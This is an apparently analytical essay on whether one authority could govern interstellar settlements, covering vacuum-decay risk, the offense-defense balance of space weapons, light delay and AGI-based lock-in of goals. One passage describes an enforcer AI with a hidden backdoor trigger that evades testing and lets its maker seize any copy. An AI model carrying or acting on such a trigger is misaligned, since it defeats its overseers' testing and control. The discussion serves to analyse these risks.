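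Ord had long thought that all settlements should accept a common constitution forbidding attacks and the preparation of advanced weapons, but he hadn't noticed that accidents could still happen even if everyone obeyed it. To keep the total risk to 1% per century with 100 billion settlements, each would have to hold its own risk to one in 10^13. Ord notes that this is the required chance of disaster, and that people wouldn't need to be that confident they had achieved it. He also suspects that the total risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people, because a good government can restrain its most careless citizen but nobody restrains the most careless government.

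This gives a singleton a role even among friendly settlements. One of Ord's remedies is to let most settlements live happily with fairly simple technology, so that they couldn't cause such a disaster. Somebody would still have to stop them from developing dangerous technology later.

### Where the calculation can fail

The formula gives an alarming answer for any *p* above zero, but Forethought notes that physics may make *p* exactly zero. Stone's conclusion that disaster is almost certain depends on his assumption that at least one such hazard is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such a hazard is possible should put the total risk at no more than 10%, however many settlements there are and however long they last.

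The formula also assumes that settlements fail independently, but they would probably share much of their science, and perhaps their safety rules. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone relies on the same flawed theory, which gives each system a risk of one in 10^11 per century, and otherwise there is no risk. The average risk per system is still one in 10^12, but the chance of disaster over ten centuries is about 10% instead of 63%. The chance is lower because the failures tend to occur together, and any after the first make no difference, since one is enough to destroy everybody.

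Settlers might also all choose restraint. Triggering vacuum decay would kill whoever did it and bring them no advantage, so it has little appeal as a weapon, and advanced societies may come to agree that nobody should risk it. Their restraint could also improve with time. If every system in the example halved its risk each century, starting from one in 10^12, the chance of disaster over the whole future would be only about 18%. Ord argues more generally that people can survive indefinitely only if they keep cutting the risk they face by some constant fraction. But every settlement would have to learn of the danger in time and keep avoiding it. Restraint also offers little protection against an experiment that everyone believes is safe, and someone might trigger decay deliberately to end vast suffering.

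One reader commenting on Stone's post suggested that the event could not catch every probe, because probes flying in opposite directions would separate at nearly twice the speed of light. Another pointed out that speeds don't add up this way in relativity. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7 of light speed move apart at 0.94 of light speed as seen from either one, so a signal from one can still reach the other. A bubble that starts 100 light-years behind a probe flying at 0.99 of light speed catches it after about 10,000 years, and much sooner if the probe stops to build copies of itself.

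A civilization could survive for a while as a thin, expanding shell around the destruction if it had a good head start and rarely stopped. The expansion of the universe would eventually protect settlements far enough away, but only after billions of years. Some people might therefore live on, but this would do little to help those in the middle, who would be most of the population.

### What physics could settle

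Better measurements could answer part of the question within decades. Hiller and colleagues estimate that cutting the uncertainties in the top quark's mass and the strength of the strong force by a factor of two to three would show whether the Standard Model's vacuum is stable. A collider that smashed electrons into their antiparticles with just enough energy to make pairs of top quarks could measure the top mass to better than 0.1 GeV, several times more precisely than this test requires.

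Those measurements would settle what the Standard Model predicts, but our universe may behave differently. In the survey, ten of the physicists said they would need a theory beyond the Standard Model to be more certain. Others suggested studying how the very early universe changed state, or studying laboratory versions of the process, such as liquid helium switching from one state to another. Whether technology could trigger decay is more a question for theorists, who would have to calculate whether anyone could gather enough Higgs particles in one place before they scattered or heated up.

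The results would change how much power a singleton needs. If physicists proved that nothing could disturb the vacuum, there would be much less reason to watch every laboratory, although hostile machines and undiscovered hazards would remain. If they found that vacuum decay required a particular kind of giant machine, an enforcer could look for that machine and leave other research alone. Enforcement would be hardest if a small, ordinary-looking laboratory could trigger a hazard, because only very close surveillance would be enough.

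Strumia thinks that people could safely collide a few particles at a time at extremely high energies to learn how much energy a lower vacuum would release. But these accelerators would be a step toward a machine that could trigger vacuum decay, so they might need the closest supervision.

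## Whether settlements could defend themselves

Much of the disagreement about a singleton depends on how hard it would be for one settlement to conquer or destroy another. If defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, independent settlements can't conquer one another and don't need a common ruler to prevent war, but nobody could correct a settlement that went wrong. If attacking takes fewer resources, every settlement has reason to fear its neighbors, as Torres predicts, though a singleton might also be able to recapture a settlement that had escaped its control.

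No interstellar war has been fought, so the arguments rest on physics. In 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighboring galaxies, each using the full energy of its stars. Millidge considers missiles, lasers and invasion fleets, and concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. The same weapons seem to work rather differently between neighboring stars, where settlers would first have to worry about them.

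### Missiles at nearly the speed of light

A fast missile arrives soon after the light of its launch. If it covers *D* light-years at a fraction β of the speed of light, the defenders have at most *D*(1/β − 1) years of warning. At 0.99 of light speed, a missile from 10 light-years away takes 10.1 years to arrive and the light of its launch takes 10, so the defenders have at most about 37 days of warning.

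| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy per kilogram | Warning from 10 light-years | Warning from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 megatons of TNT | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 28 megatons | 13 months | 280,000 years |
| 0.99 | 130 megatons | 37 days | 25,000 years |
| 0.999 | 460 megatons | 4 days | 2,500 years |

A missile of less than 800 tonnes travelling at 99% of light speed would carry about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, commonly estimated at 100 million megatons.

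By the time the defenders see the launch, the missile has already covered 99% of the distance. If they fire a laser at once, the beam meets the missile 18 days later, about halfway through the remaining distance. A sideways push of 4 meters per second, roughly a running pace, would then be enough to make it miss a planet the size of Earth, so the defenders don't have to destroy it. Because the missile is flying into the beam, the light also strikes it nearly 200 times as intensely as it would strike a stationary target. The core of the case for defense that Wiblin presents is that launching a missile takes an enormous amount of energy and deflecting it takes very little.

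An attacker has some ways to counter these defenses. A missile with sensors and an engine can steer back on course, so the defenders have to blind it, break it or push it further off course than its fuel can correct. They also have to detect it in time. If they missed the launch and first saw the missile when it was as far away as Neptune is from the Sun, they would have about two and a half minutes. In Wiblin's scenario, defenders place sentinel probes far outside their territory, but a sentinel one light-year out would give less than four days' warning at this speed. An attacker could also send thousands of missiles timed to arrive together.

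Dust helps defenders against fast missiles, because a collision releases the same energy whichever side is moving. A grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit a missile at 0.99 of light speed with the energy of about 130 kilograms of TNT. A screen as wide as Earth, with one such grain per square meter, would weigh only about 130 tonnes. The screen would have to be far enough from the planet for the wreckage to spread and miss it, and a heavy missile might get through. Covering every direction for years would take much more dust.

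Attackers can also use debris. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), an essay on fighting inside a solar system, describes an attacker who fills the space around a planet with projectiles until the area is too dangerous for habitats. People living in an asteroid belt would be fairly safe from this. The essay also argues that a dispersed side has the advantage over a compact one, which has much more space to search. A government based on Earth would be the compact side, with billions of people on a planet that can't move. A few thousand rebels in the outer solar system could therefore threaten it long before they were equally powerful.

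### Lasers and moving targets

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Wiblin describes collectors across a galaxy focusing 10^35 watts on a single target. He says this would destroy Earth in a few microseconds, although his figures give about a millisecond.

A neighboring settlement that used a Dyson swarm to focus its star's entire output on Earth would deliver enough energy to boil away the oceans in about 10 seconds. Focusing infrared light on an Earth-sized spot from 10 light-years away would take a laser array only about 20 kilometers wide. From Andromeda, the array would have to be about 5 million kilometers wide.

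A distant attacker would have trouble aiming a beam at a target that can move. An attacker 10 light-years away sees its target as it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict 20 years of the target's movement. That is easy for a planet, but a habitat with engines can change course in that time. Lukas Finnveden made this point to Stone, saying that defenders could "jiggle" whatever they wanted to protect, though he added that it was only one argument and didn't make him very confident.

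A habitat's random changes in speed have to be fairly large to protect it. If it changes its speed by one meter per second at a random moment, it could end up anywhere within about 630,000 kilometers of its predicted position. An attacker could spread the output of a Sun-like star over that whole area and still hit every part of it with light five times as intense as at the Sun's surface. If the habitat can change its speed by one kilometer per second, which present-day spacecraft can do, the same beam would be spread so widely that its intensity would be less than a quarter of ordinary sunlight. Unlike cities on planets, habitats with engines this capable could therefore survive a neighbor's laser.

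A settlement's ability to evade attack depends heavily on distance. An attacker sees where the settlement was when the light left it, and the settlement can keep moving until a weapon arrives. Between galaxies this delay is 5 million years, long enough for even a slow drift to hide a target. Between Earth and Mars it is under an hour, so a habitat moving off course at one kilometer per second would still be within about 3,000 kilometers of where the attacker expected it.

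### Taking a star from its owners

An invader that wants to take over a settlement's star, rather than just destroy the settlement, has to stop when it arrives. Even for a perfect rocket, carrying the fuel to brake from 0.99 of light speed raises the launch energy about 14-fold.

Braking is also very visible, since the ship's exhaust points toward the defenders. A ship slowing from 0.99 of light speed at the strength of Earth's gravity needs almost seven years and six light-years to stop. The light from its engines would reach the defenders about 11 months before the ship did. When it arrived, the ship would be moving slowly and would be 10 years by radio from its makers, while the defenders would have factories and a star's worth of power.

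The defenders have that power only if they have had time to build it. Suppose industry in a new system starts with one gigawatt and doubles every year. It would take about 58 years to use the whole output of a Sun-like star. An attacker who landed 30 years after the settlers and grew at the same rate would face defenders with about a billion times its power. An attacker who landed only three years after them, like the nightwatchman chasing a rogue probe in the earlier example, would face eight times its power and might win with better weapons. The chance of correcting a settlement by force therefore shrinks very quickly after the settlers land.

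Wiblin draws a similar conclusion for galaxies. Whoever settles one first will probably keep it, so a relatively short land grab, lasting perhaps a few million years, would permanently determine who owns what. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by staying at home than by invading a neighbor. He makes an exception for attackers who value destroying the other side for its own sake. This exception matters a lot for settlements around neighboring stars, which are much easier to destroy than to conquer.

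### Stone's change of view

Stone's 2025 post concluded that conflicts between star systems "will be offence-dominant" in the long run. He argued that destructive power has always grown faster than the power to protect. For example, countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He also couldn't imagine a defense against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defenses and redesigned itself to beat them. He admitted in the notes that most people he had talked to disagreed, and that defenders might have the advantage at first, perhaps until settlers could use all of a star's energy.

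The nuclear comparison shows that destruction can take few resources, as the laser figures also suggest. It doesn't show the same for conquest, and nuclear powers have been very hard to conquer. The argument about the redesigning probe is less convincing, because the defenders can redesign too, with more resources and shorter delays.

By his 2026 essay, Stone had come to think that physics suggests defenders would have the advantage. He still listed the question among the big uncertainties, because what matters is the size of that advantage, which he thought was hard to determine.

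A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about Locusts put the chance that space combat mostly favors defense at perhaps 80%, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily protect them. The commenter concluded that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Even if the 80% is right, that estimate of the loss seems too low, because strong defenses would also protect every star the Locusts reached first.

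All of these numbers are personal judgments, not derived from a model. The commenter's main reason for doubt is that the most efficient large structures, such as Dyson swarms, may be unable to dodge quickly enough. Settlers would then have to give up those structures to be safe. Attackers might also learn to set off something like a supernova. No defense works against vacuum decay, the extreme case, which the commenter set aside as a separate problem.

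Based on the physics, defenders probably have a strong advantage against attacks from other galaxies. They probably also have one against attacks from other stars if they live in scattered, mobile habitats and have had decades to prepare. Settlers on a planet near a hostile neighbor with a Dyson swarm probably don't have this advantage.

### What safety would allow

Defense matters for values as well as survival. Bostrom feared that competition would wear away everything people value, and that only a singleton could stop it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers but took the land because there were more of them.

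Assadi sees three ways to prevent such a future. A world government could ban the practices that give a competitive edge, or several powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let local authorities ignore their competitors. A settlement that nobody could conquer could spend its star's energy on music, for example, and give up only growth.

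He suggests that the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, once had this kind of protection. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents, but the islanders could live as they liked until ships could reach the most remote islands, and some still do. Britain founded a penal colony on the Andamans in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the Great Andamanese within decades. The sea had protected them only while other people's ships were poor. Space settlers would need an advantage that would last after technology stopped improving, or one that rested on something permanent, such as the expansion of the universe.

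Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who put these at 50%, 60% and 20% would get at least 6%. If the last figure were 60%, the bound would be 18%. He doesn't defend particular numbers. His point is that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

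He doubts that settlements can rely on defense. It is unclear whether technology will ultimately favor attack or defense, and settlers might have to give up comforts now to win a safe territory they would enjoy only much later. Competition may also change what people want before the safe period begins, the same problem Shulman's Eudaimonians face.

### The size of the advantage

"Defense-dominant" describes a fight between equals, but a singleton could have far more resources than a rogue settlement. Suppose that an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win. Based on the count of 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, a singleton that controlled every star within about 19 light-years of the rogue would have enough. If it needed 1,000 times the resources, it would have to gather forces from as far as 41 light-years away, and the rogue might spread in the meantime.

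The same arithmetic applies to a conqueror. Each captured star would help it take the next, so a defensive advantage of 100 to one might protect settlements from their neighbors but not from an alliance of 200 systems. Independent settlements would be permanently safe only if the defensive advantage exceeded the size of any empire that could form. Assadi similarly argues that the more technology favors defense, the bigger the lead a country on Earth would need to conquer the world. A very strong defensive advantage would therefore make a singleton harder to build by force and less necessary for preventing war.

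Strong defenses would also change what a singleton has to do to keep its supremacy. If its own defenses were nearly perfect, an escaped colony would be no military threat, and the singleton could let it go. The singleton would still have other reasons for control, such as suffering inside the colony, vacuum decay and the race for stars, but it would have to act on them before the colony had built its defenses. An enforcer already living in the colony wouldn't need to break through those defenses, which might even protect it from outside interference.

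If attackers had the advantage, a singleton could act later, because it could still reach a rogue settlement and destroy it. But it might have to kill everyone there, and the settlement would have a strong reason to strike first.

### What evidence could bear on it

The most useful evidence would probably come from engineering within the solar system. Builders of large habitats will learn how much less efficient mobile ones are, which is the commenter's main worry. Astronomers could test how far away they can detect a small, cold, fast-moving object. The growth rate of the first self-replicating factories would show how long a new settlement stays vulnerable.

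Conflict in Earth orbit is a poorer guide, and military writers disagree about whether it favors attackers. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking give attackers the advantage and make conflict more likely. Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that the common belief in this advantage is mistaken and drives states into arms races. Even if Goodman is right, his conclusion may not apply to settlements light-years apart, because satellites follow predictable paths and are close enough to their enemies for signals to arrive within seconds.

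Townsend's argument may still partly apply to settlers, who would act on their beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would have trouble checking those beliefs because each side would hide its best weapons. If most settlers wrongly thought that attackers would win, they might arm and strike early even though their defenses would have kept them safe. Townsend recommends that states invest in robust defenses, and settlers could do much the same by scattering their habitats, which would protect them without threatening anyone.

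## Whether one authority can hold across light-years

Settlers who scatter for safety also become harder to govern. The average star within 100 light-years is 75 light-years away, so a typical settlement in that region that asked Earth to rule on a dispute would wait 150 years for the answer, and the dispute would probably be over by then. A singleton that works by giving orders would struggle to run even this region, which holds about 15,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars.

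According to an essay in The Space Review, "Empire depends on simultaneity". Orders are of little use if the facts have changed by the time they arrive. The essay suggests one form of command that tolerates delay, an access key that expires. If a settlement's reactor shut down unless a new code arrived every century, Earth could punish disobedience by staying silent. But this wouldn't work on a self-sufficient settlement, which could build another reactor.

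Agents with the same goals could act together at any distance without waiting for messages, much as two copies of a chess program can choose the same move in the same position without communicating. Bostrom's definition allows for a singleton of this kind. Its settlements would still need some conventions from before they separated, such as a tie-breaking rule. If two settlements sent probes to the same empty star, their shared goals might not determine which probe should turn back. The settlements would also have to keep the same goals for thousands or millions of years, which is much harder.

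### Forgan's tests of galactic hegemony

The astronomer Duncan Forgan studied whether one culture could spread its rules through a galaxy. He was testing the zoo hypothesis, the idea that we see no aliens because they have agreed to leave Earth alone. A single dissenter could break such an agreement, so it has to bind every civilization, much as a singleton's rules do. Another researcher, Hair, had proposed that the first civilization might have the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years and could then pass its culture on to each newcomer.

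Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, added the distances between civilizations to this picture. His test is the quantity

*H* = (*ct*)² − *d*²

where *t* is the time between the emergence of one civilization and the next, *d* is the distance between them, and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, the older civilization's signals arrive before the younger one can receive radio messages, so they can shape its culture from the start. If *H* is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first.

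In his simpler model, Forgan placed up to 10,000 civilizations at random in a ring around the galaxy's center, each emerging at a random time. Over 10,000 runs, *H* kept switching between positive and negative. He then used a more detailed simulation of stars and planets. Even when civilizations were rare and up to 300 million years apart, each of the 30 runs contained at least one break in the chain. When they were common, *H* was almost never much above zero.

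The test is stricter than it needs to be, because it compares each civilization only with the next one to emerge. Two new civilizations that cannot influence each other might both have heard from a much older one. Forgan accepted that one very long-lived civilization could link such civilizations in this way, but he thought it unlikely.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) counted the separate groups that civilizations would form. The first civilization to emerge leads the first group. A later one joins if the leader's signal reaches it before it emerges and their lifetimes allow them to communicate. Otherwise, it may found its own group. With lifetimes of 100,000 years and more than 1,000 civilizations emerging within a few million years of one another, about three groups formed. When emergence times were spread over hundreds of millions of years, every civilization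 was alone unless there were more than 300 of them. Forgan concluded that a single galaxy-wide group would need many civilizations that last several million years on average and emerge no more than a few million years apart. He also found that one ancient civilization was not enough to unite the rest.

That last finding probably depends on how the model assigns lifetimes. No two points in Forgan's ring are more than about 65,000 light-years apart, so a civilization that emerged first and never died would reach everyone who emerged at least 65,000 years later. The main obstacle in his model is therefore how soon civilizations die, and distance matters mostly because of that.

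Forgan's civilizations also evolve independently, whereas settlers from Earth would start with a common culture and would only need to preserve it. Whether they could do so depends on whether anything can hold the same goals for a million years.

### Copying a goal without errors

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it possible for one authority to hold across light-years. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that with AGI, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

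A written text preserves only part of what its writers meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would think of a new technology. An institution could instead store its goals in a mind that runs as software, which could answer questions about cases its makers never considered. The institution could copy that mind exactly, because software is a string of digits and digital errors are easy to correct.

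The simplest way to preserve a goal is to store many copies and correct errors by majority vote. Suppose a settlement keeps 51 copies, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year. Once a year a machine compares the copies and restores the majority value. The chance that most copies of a given bit flip in the same year is about 2 in 10^38. If the goal takes up 125 terabytes, and 10^11 settlements each keep it for a billion years, there are 10^35 opportunities for a lasting error, so the chance of even one anywhere is about 0.2%.

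Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and better codes need far less duplication. The same method works for calculation if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a calculation that would otherwise take *w* steps then takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. An earthquake or a meteor could destroy every copy in one place, so the institution would store copies in many places.

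Error correction assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, and it protects only the digits that encode a goal. The goal can therefore still change if the world changes around it, its keepers reinterpret it, or somebody tampers with it.

### Changed circumstances, reinterpretation and tampering

An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning changes it. If its goals were stored in a separate file, it could learn without changing them. Human values seem to be spread through our habits, intuitions and ways of thinking instead, and an AI's values may be too. Its goals would also refer to other concepts that may shift. An enforcer ordered to prevent extreme suffering would have to decide whether some new kind of mind could suffer, and its original instructions might not settle the question.

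Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that whenever a hard case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The copy would have had no time to drift. But after a million years the explanation might be very long, and whoever wrote it could influence the verdict. The institution could therefore present the evidence and arguments to many copies in different orders and let them discuss the answer.

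Somebody still has to distinguish drift from learning. The paper proposes three signs of drift:

1. The better-informed copy wants something that plainly contradicts the original goal.
2. A less-informed copy, after hearing an honest summary of the better-informed copy's reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule that nobody was ever meant to break.
3. The copies reach different verdicts depending on something that they themselves think shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments.

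If an argument kept causing trouble, a cautious institution could choose a safe but second-best option and avoid the argument from then on. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

A single authority is harder to maintain between stars. For a complex goal, the paper favors one central interpreter, because separate interpreters may acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. Light delay makes a central interpreter too slow for urgent cases, so each star system would need its own, and even identical minds can reach different conclusions from different evidence. A short code leaves less to interpret, which favors a minimal singleton. A ban on vacuum decay would need little interpretation, though a ban on extreme suffering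 would need a great deal.

Majority voting doesn't protect against a saboteur who can corrupt most of the copies at once. The paper's solution is an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could, if necessary, assign a loyal AI to watch every person. The institution would also have to stop people from leaving without permission, since anyone who got away could build a rival civilization.

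This protects an enforcer from the settlers but not from its own makers. One of them could build in a hidden trigger that is easy to recognize but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Testers couldn't produce the trigger, so the enforcer would pass every test. The paper suggests extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, and tools that let supervisors read an AI's thoughts. If both measures failed, whoever knew the trigger could take over any copy that received it.

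### One failure in 10^13

The limit Toby Ord worked out for settlements also applies to their enforcers. If 10^11 settled systems each have an enforcer and failures are independent, keeping the chance of any failure to 1% requires each enforcer to have only about a one in 10^13 chance of failing during its whole period of service. Testing can't show that an enforcer is this reliable. If *n* trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10^13 would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure, each simulating an enforcer's entire service.

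Several enforcers in each system would help. If three separately designed AIs could each stop a forbidden experiment, and their failures were independent, each could fail as often as one time in 22,000. Independence is doubtful, though, because settlers who learned to fool one AI might be able to fool all three. If the chance of that were one in a billion in each of 100 billion systems, it would happen in about 100 of them.

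The requirement of one in 10^13 applies only to faults that arise separately in each system, because a design flaw shared by all the enforcers counts only once. Error correction handles random hardware faults very well, but it does much less when an unusual local situation confuses an otherwise sound enforcer, and 10^11 systems would produce many unusual situations.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that one dominant institution could notice its mistakes and adapt, so that few would be fatal. That seems plausible for an institution on one planet. Preventing vacuum decay across a galaxy would take more reliability than they claim, because a single failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

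### Settlers who drift apart and societies that agree

A singleton without enforcers, held together only by a shared moral code, would depend on settlers continuing to follow that code. Human values change as people age, face social pressure, go hungry or hear new arguments. If each settlement had a 1% chance of abandoning the code every 1,000 years, about 37% would still follow it after 100,000 years, roughly the time a signal takes to cross the galaxy.

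Longer lives might slow ideological change, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

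Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilization could keep spreading but lose its original aims, so that we might say a new civilization had replaced it. He finds it unclear whether such changes would generally be for the better. The settlers could keep the peace without a singleton if their aims all changed in harmless ways, but nobody could guarantee this in advance.

Distant cultures might also come to share basic values. Bostrom counts a set of advanced cultures with the same basic values as a singleton, and this kind would need no messages because each culture would work out the values for itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention two ways this could happen. There may be moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover, or something like evidential cooperation may work. In evidential cooperation, if distant agents reason as you do, your decision to cooperate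 is evidence that they will cooperate too, which gives all of you a reason to cooperate without any contact.

Even if careful thinkers agreed, not everyone would. According to the paper, its argument about lasting goals would still hold for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions, and one such institution might be enough to cause a disaster. A cult that forbade moral inquiry could still want to destroy the universe long after everyone else had agreed not to.

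Moral convergence also weakens the case for enforcers with fixed codes. An enforcer that avoids unsettling arguments will keep its original code, including any mistakes in it. If the settlers it watches discover the moral truth, it will still be strong enough to overrule them. People who expect convergence should therefore want a code that can change in response to good arguments, even though bad arguments could then change it too. People who doubt convergence have more reason to accept a fixed code, at least one as short as a ban on destroying everything.

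### What can still be reached

Beyond the galaxy, the expansion of the universe can prevent contact as well as delay it. The expansion is speeding up, and under the standard theory distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light sent toward a distant enough galaxy will never arrive, because the space ahead of it grows too quickly.

Ord calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It extends 16.5 billion light-years in every direction, measured by where galaxies are today, and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see. Long-exposure pictures like the Hubble Deep Field mainly show galaxies beyond this horizon, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). We see them by light they emitted long ago, but nothing we send now will reach them.

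On this measure, the radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year. The loss remains a tiny share of the whole for a very long time.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
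| 150 billion years | Only the 55 or so in our own group |

These shares are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light, although slower ships reach far fewer galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, settlers could reach only a thousandth as much matter as they could at nearly light speed.

Two-way contact has a shorter range than one-way travel. A traveler who goes more than 8.2 billion light-years, even at nearly light speed, can never return or send a message home. The region within that distance holds about 2 billion galaxies, about a tenth of those that settlers could reach. A government that needed reports from its settlements could cover only those 2 billion. It could send new rules to the others but would never learn whether anyone followed them.

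The settlers would also lose touch with one another. Suppose two ships leave Earth in opposite directions at nearly light speed. By the time each has covered 5.5 billion light-years, the distance that light can still cover has fallen from 16.5 to 11 billion light-years, which is also the distance between the ships. If they go any farther, neither can ever send anything to the other. Earth, halfway between them, could still reach both.

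For billions of years, settlements' regions of influence would overlap, which complicates Bostrom's picture of several singletons too far apart to affect one another. Settlement A could affect B, and B could affect C, while A and C remained permanently out of contact. An authority in the middle could influence both ends without being able to make them act together, and a bubble of vacuum decay that started there could destroy both.

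### When galaxy groups lose contact

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, so the expansion doesn't pull them apart. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years light will no longer be able to travel from the Local Group to its nearest neighbor, and that other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Two earlier calculations gave 100 billion and 175 billion years. For ships limited to 2% of light speed, isolation comes after about 80 billion years.

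Ord divides the future at this point into an era of connection and an era of isolation. During the era of connection, settlements have to keep their goals in harmony, because a war or a dangerous ideology in one place can spread to others. Neighboring groups could exchange messages hundreds of times before they lost contact. In the era of isolation, a disaster in one group can't reach any other, and Ord thinks each could safely have much more liberty.

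Isolation therefore removes both the means of central rule and the main reasons for it. No group could send orders, fleets or probes to another, and none would need to, because nothing the others did could affect it. If 1% of the groups destroyed themselves, the other 99% would carry on without knowing. Concern for the inhabitants of other groups would remain a reason, but nobody outside could help them.

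The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by then, and the remaining dwarf galaxies in their group will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. The inhabitants of the merged galaxy, like those of any other group, would have as much reason as ever to want a common authority. They might have a singleton while a neighboring group had none.

A founding society would have to prepare for isolation long before contact ended. For a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, Ord's formula implies that messages sent from Earth more than about 8 billion years from now will never arrive. After that, the settlers' only laws from Earth would be those they brought with them and those Earth had already sent. If the original design was wrong and nobody corrected it in time, nobody outside the galaxy could ever correct it. Good values would last only if the settlers or their machines could maintain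 them without outside help.

### If dark energy is not constant

All of these dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called *w*, is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that if *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable region is still finite. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no horizon, and a ship could eventually reach any galaxy. If *w* is below −1, the expansion will one day tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

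Evidence since Ord wrote has made the assumption less secure. Turyshev's *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) reviews a large survey of galaxy distances and finds that, combined with other data, it mildly conflicts with constant dark energy, though errors in supernova measurements could bias the result. In June, Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reported that the acceleration was continuing. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another major galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory. The same month, Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) described a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse.

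Galaxy groups will become permanently isolated from one another only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If dark energy faded enough, they would never lose contact for good, and one settlement's mistake could threaten all the others for as long as anyone survived. The number of galaxies within reach of one another would also keep growing, so the 10^11 enforcers in the reliability calculation would be a small part of the total. An enforcer designed to switch itself off after isolation should therefore measure the expansion itself instead of relying on a date calculated today, and keep working if other galaxies stayed within reach.

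## How much time there is before cheap interstellar launch

The enforcer, whether an AI on every probe or a police force at the launch site, has to be ready before anyone launches a ship that nobody could overtake. That deadline depends on how fast ships can travel and on when anyone will have enough energy to launch fast ones. Estimates of how long it would take to build the energy supply range from a few years to more than two centuries, and nobody knows when construction could start.

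### Why slow ships matter less

If a ship flies to a star at distance *D* at speed *v*₁, a faster ship with speed *v*₂ can leave up to *D*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) later and still arrive first. The table gives this maximum delay for a faster ship flying at 99% of light speed, ignoring the time both ships need to accelerate and brake.

| Speed of the first ship | Margin to the nearest star | Margin to a star 100 light-years away |
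|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1's speed | 75,000 years | 1.8 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 38 years | 900 years |
| 50% of light speed | 4 years | 99 years |
| 90% of light speed | 5 months | 10 years |

A pursuer that wanted time to prepare before the others landed would have to leave sooner than this.

The first missions will probably belong in the top row. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) discusses a plan to make the first deliberate launch toward another star, at roughly the speed of the Voyager probes. Even if such a craft carried a self-replicating factory, a government would have tens of thousands of years to overtake it. If the craft traveled at half the speed of light, a government that waited more than four years to respond could not reach the nearest star first. Control therefore has to be ready by the time anyone can launch that fast, which takes a great deal of energy.

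### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) works out how a civilization could get that energy. They wanted to show that an advanced society could easily send probes to every reachable galaxy, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen aliens. They assume people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including building machines that think and copy themselves, and that machines can take over any task. They expect self-replicating machines and AI within "the next few millennia", and their timetable starts only after both exist.

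The plan begins on Mercury:

1. Robots build one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface.
2. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space.
3. Factories turn half of the rock into thin mirrors and other solar equipment and put it in orbit around the Sun. Each batch takes five years.
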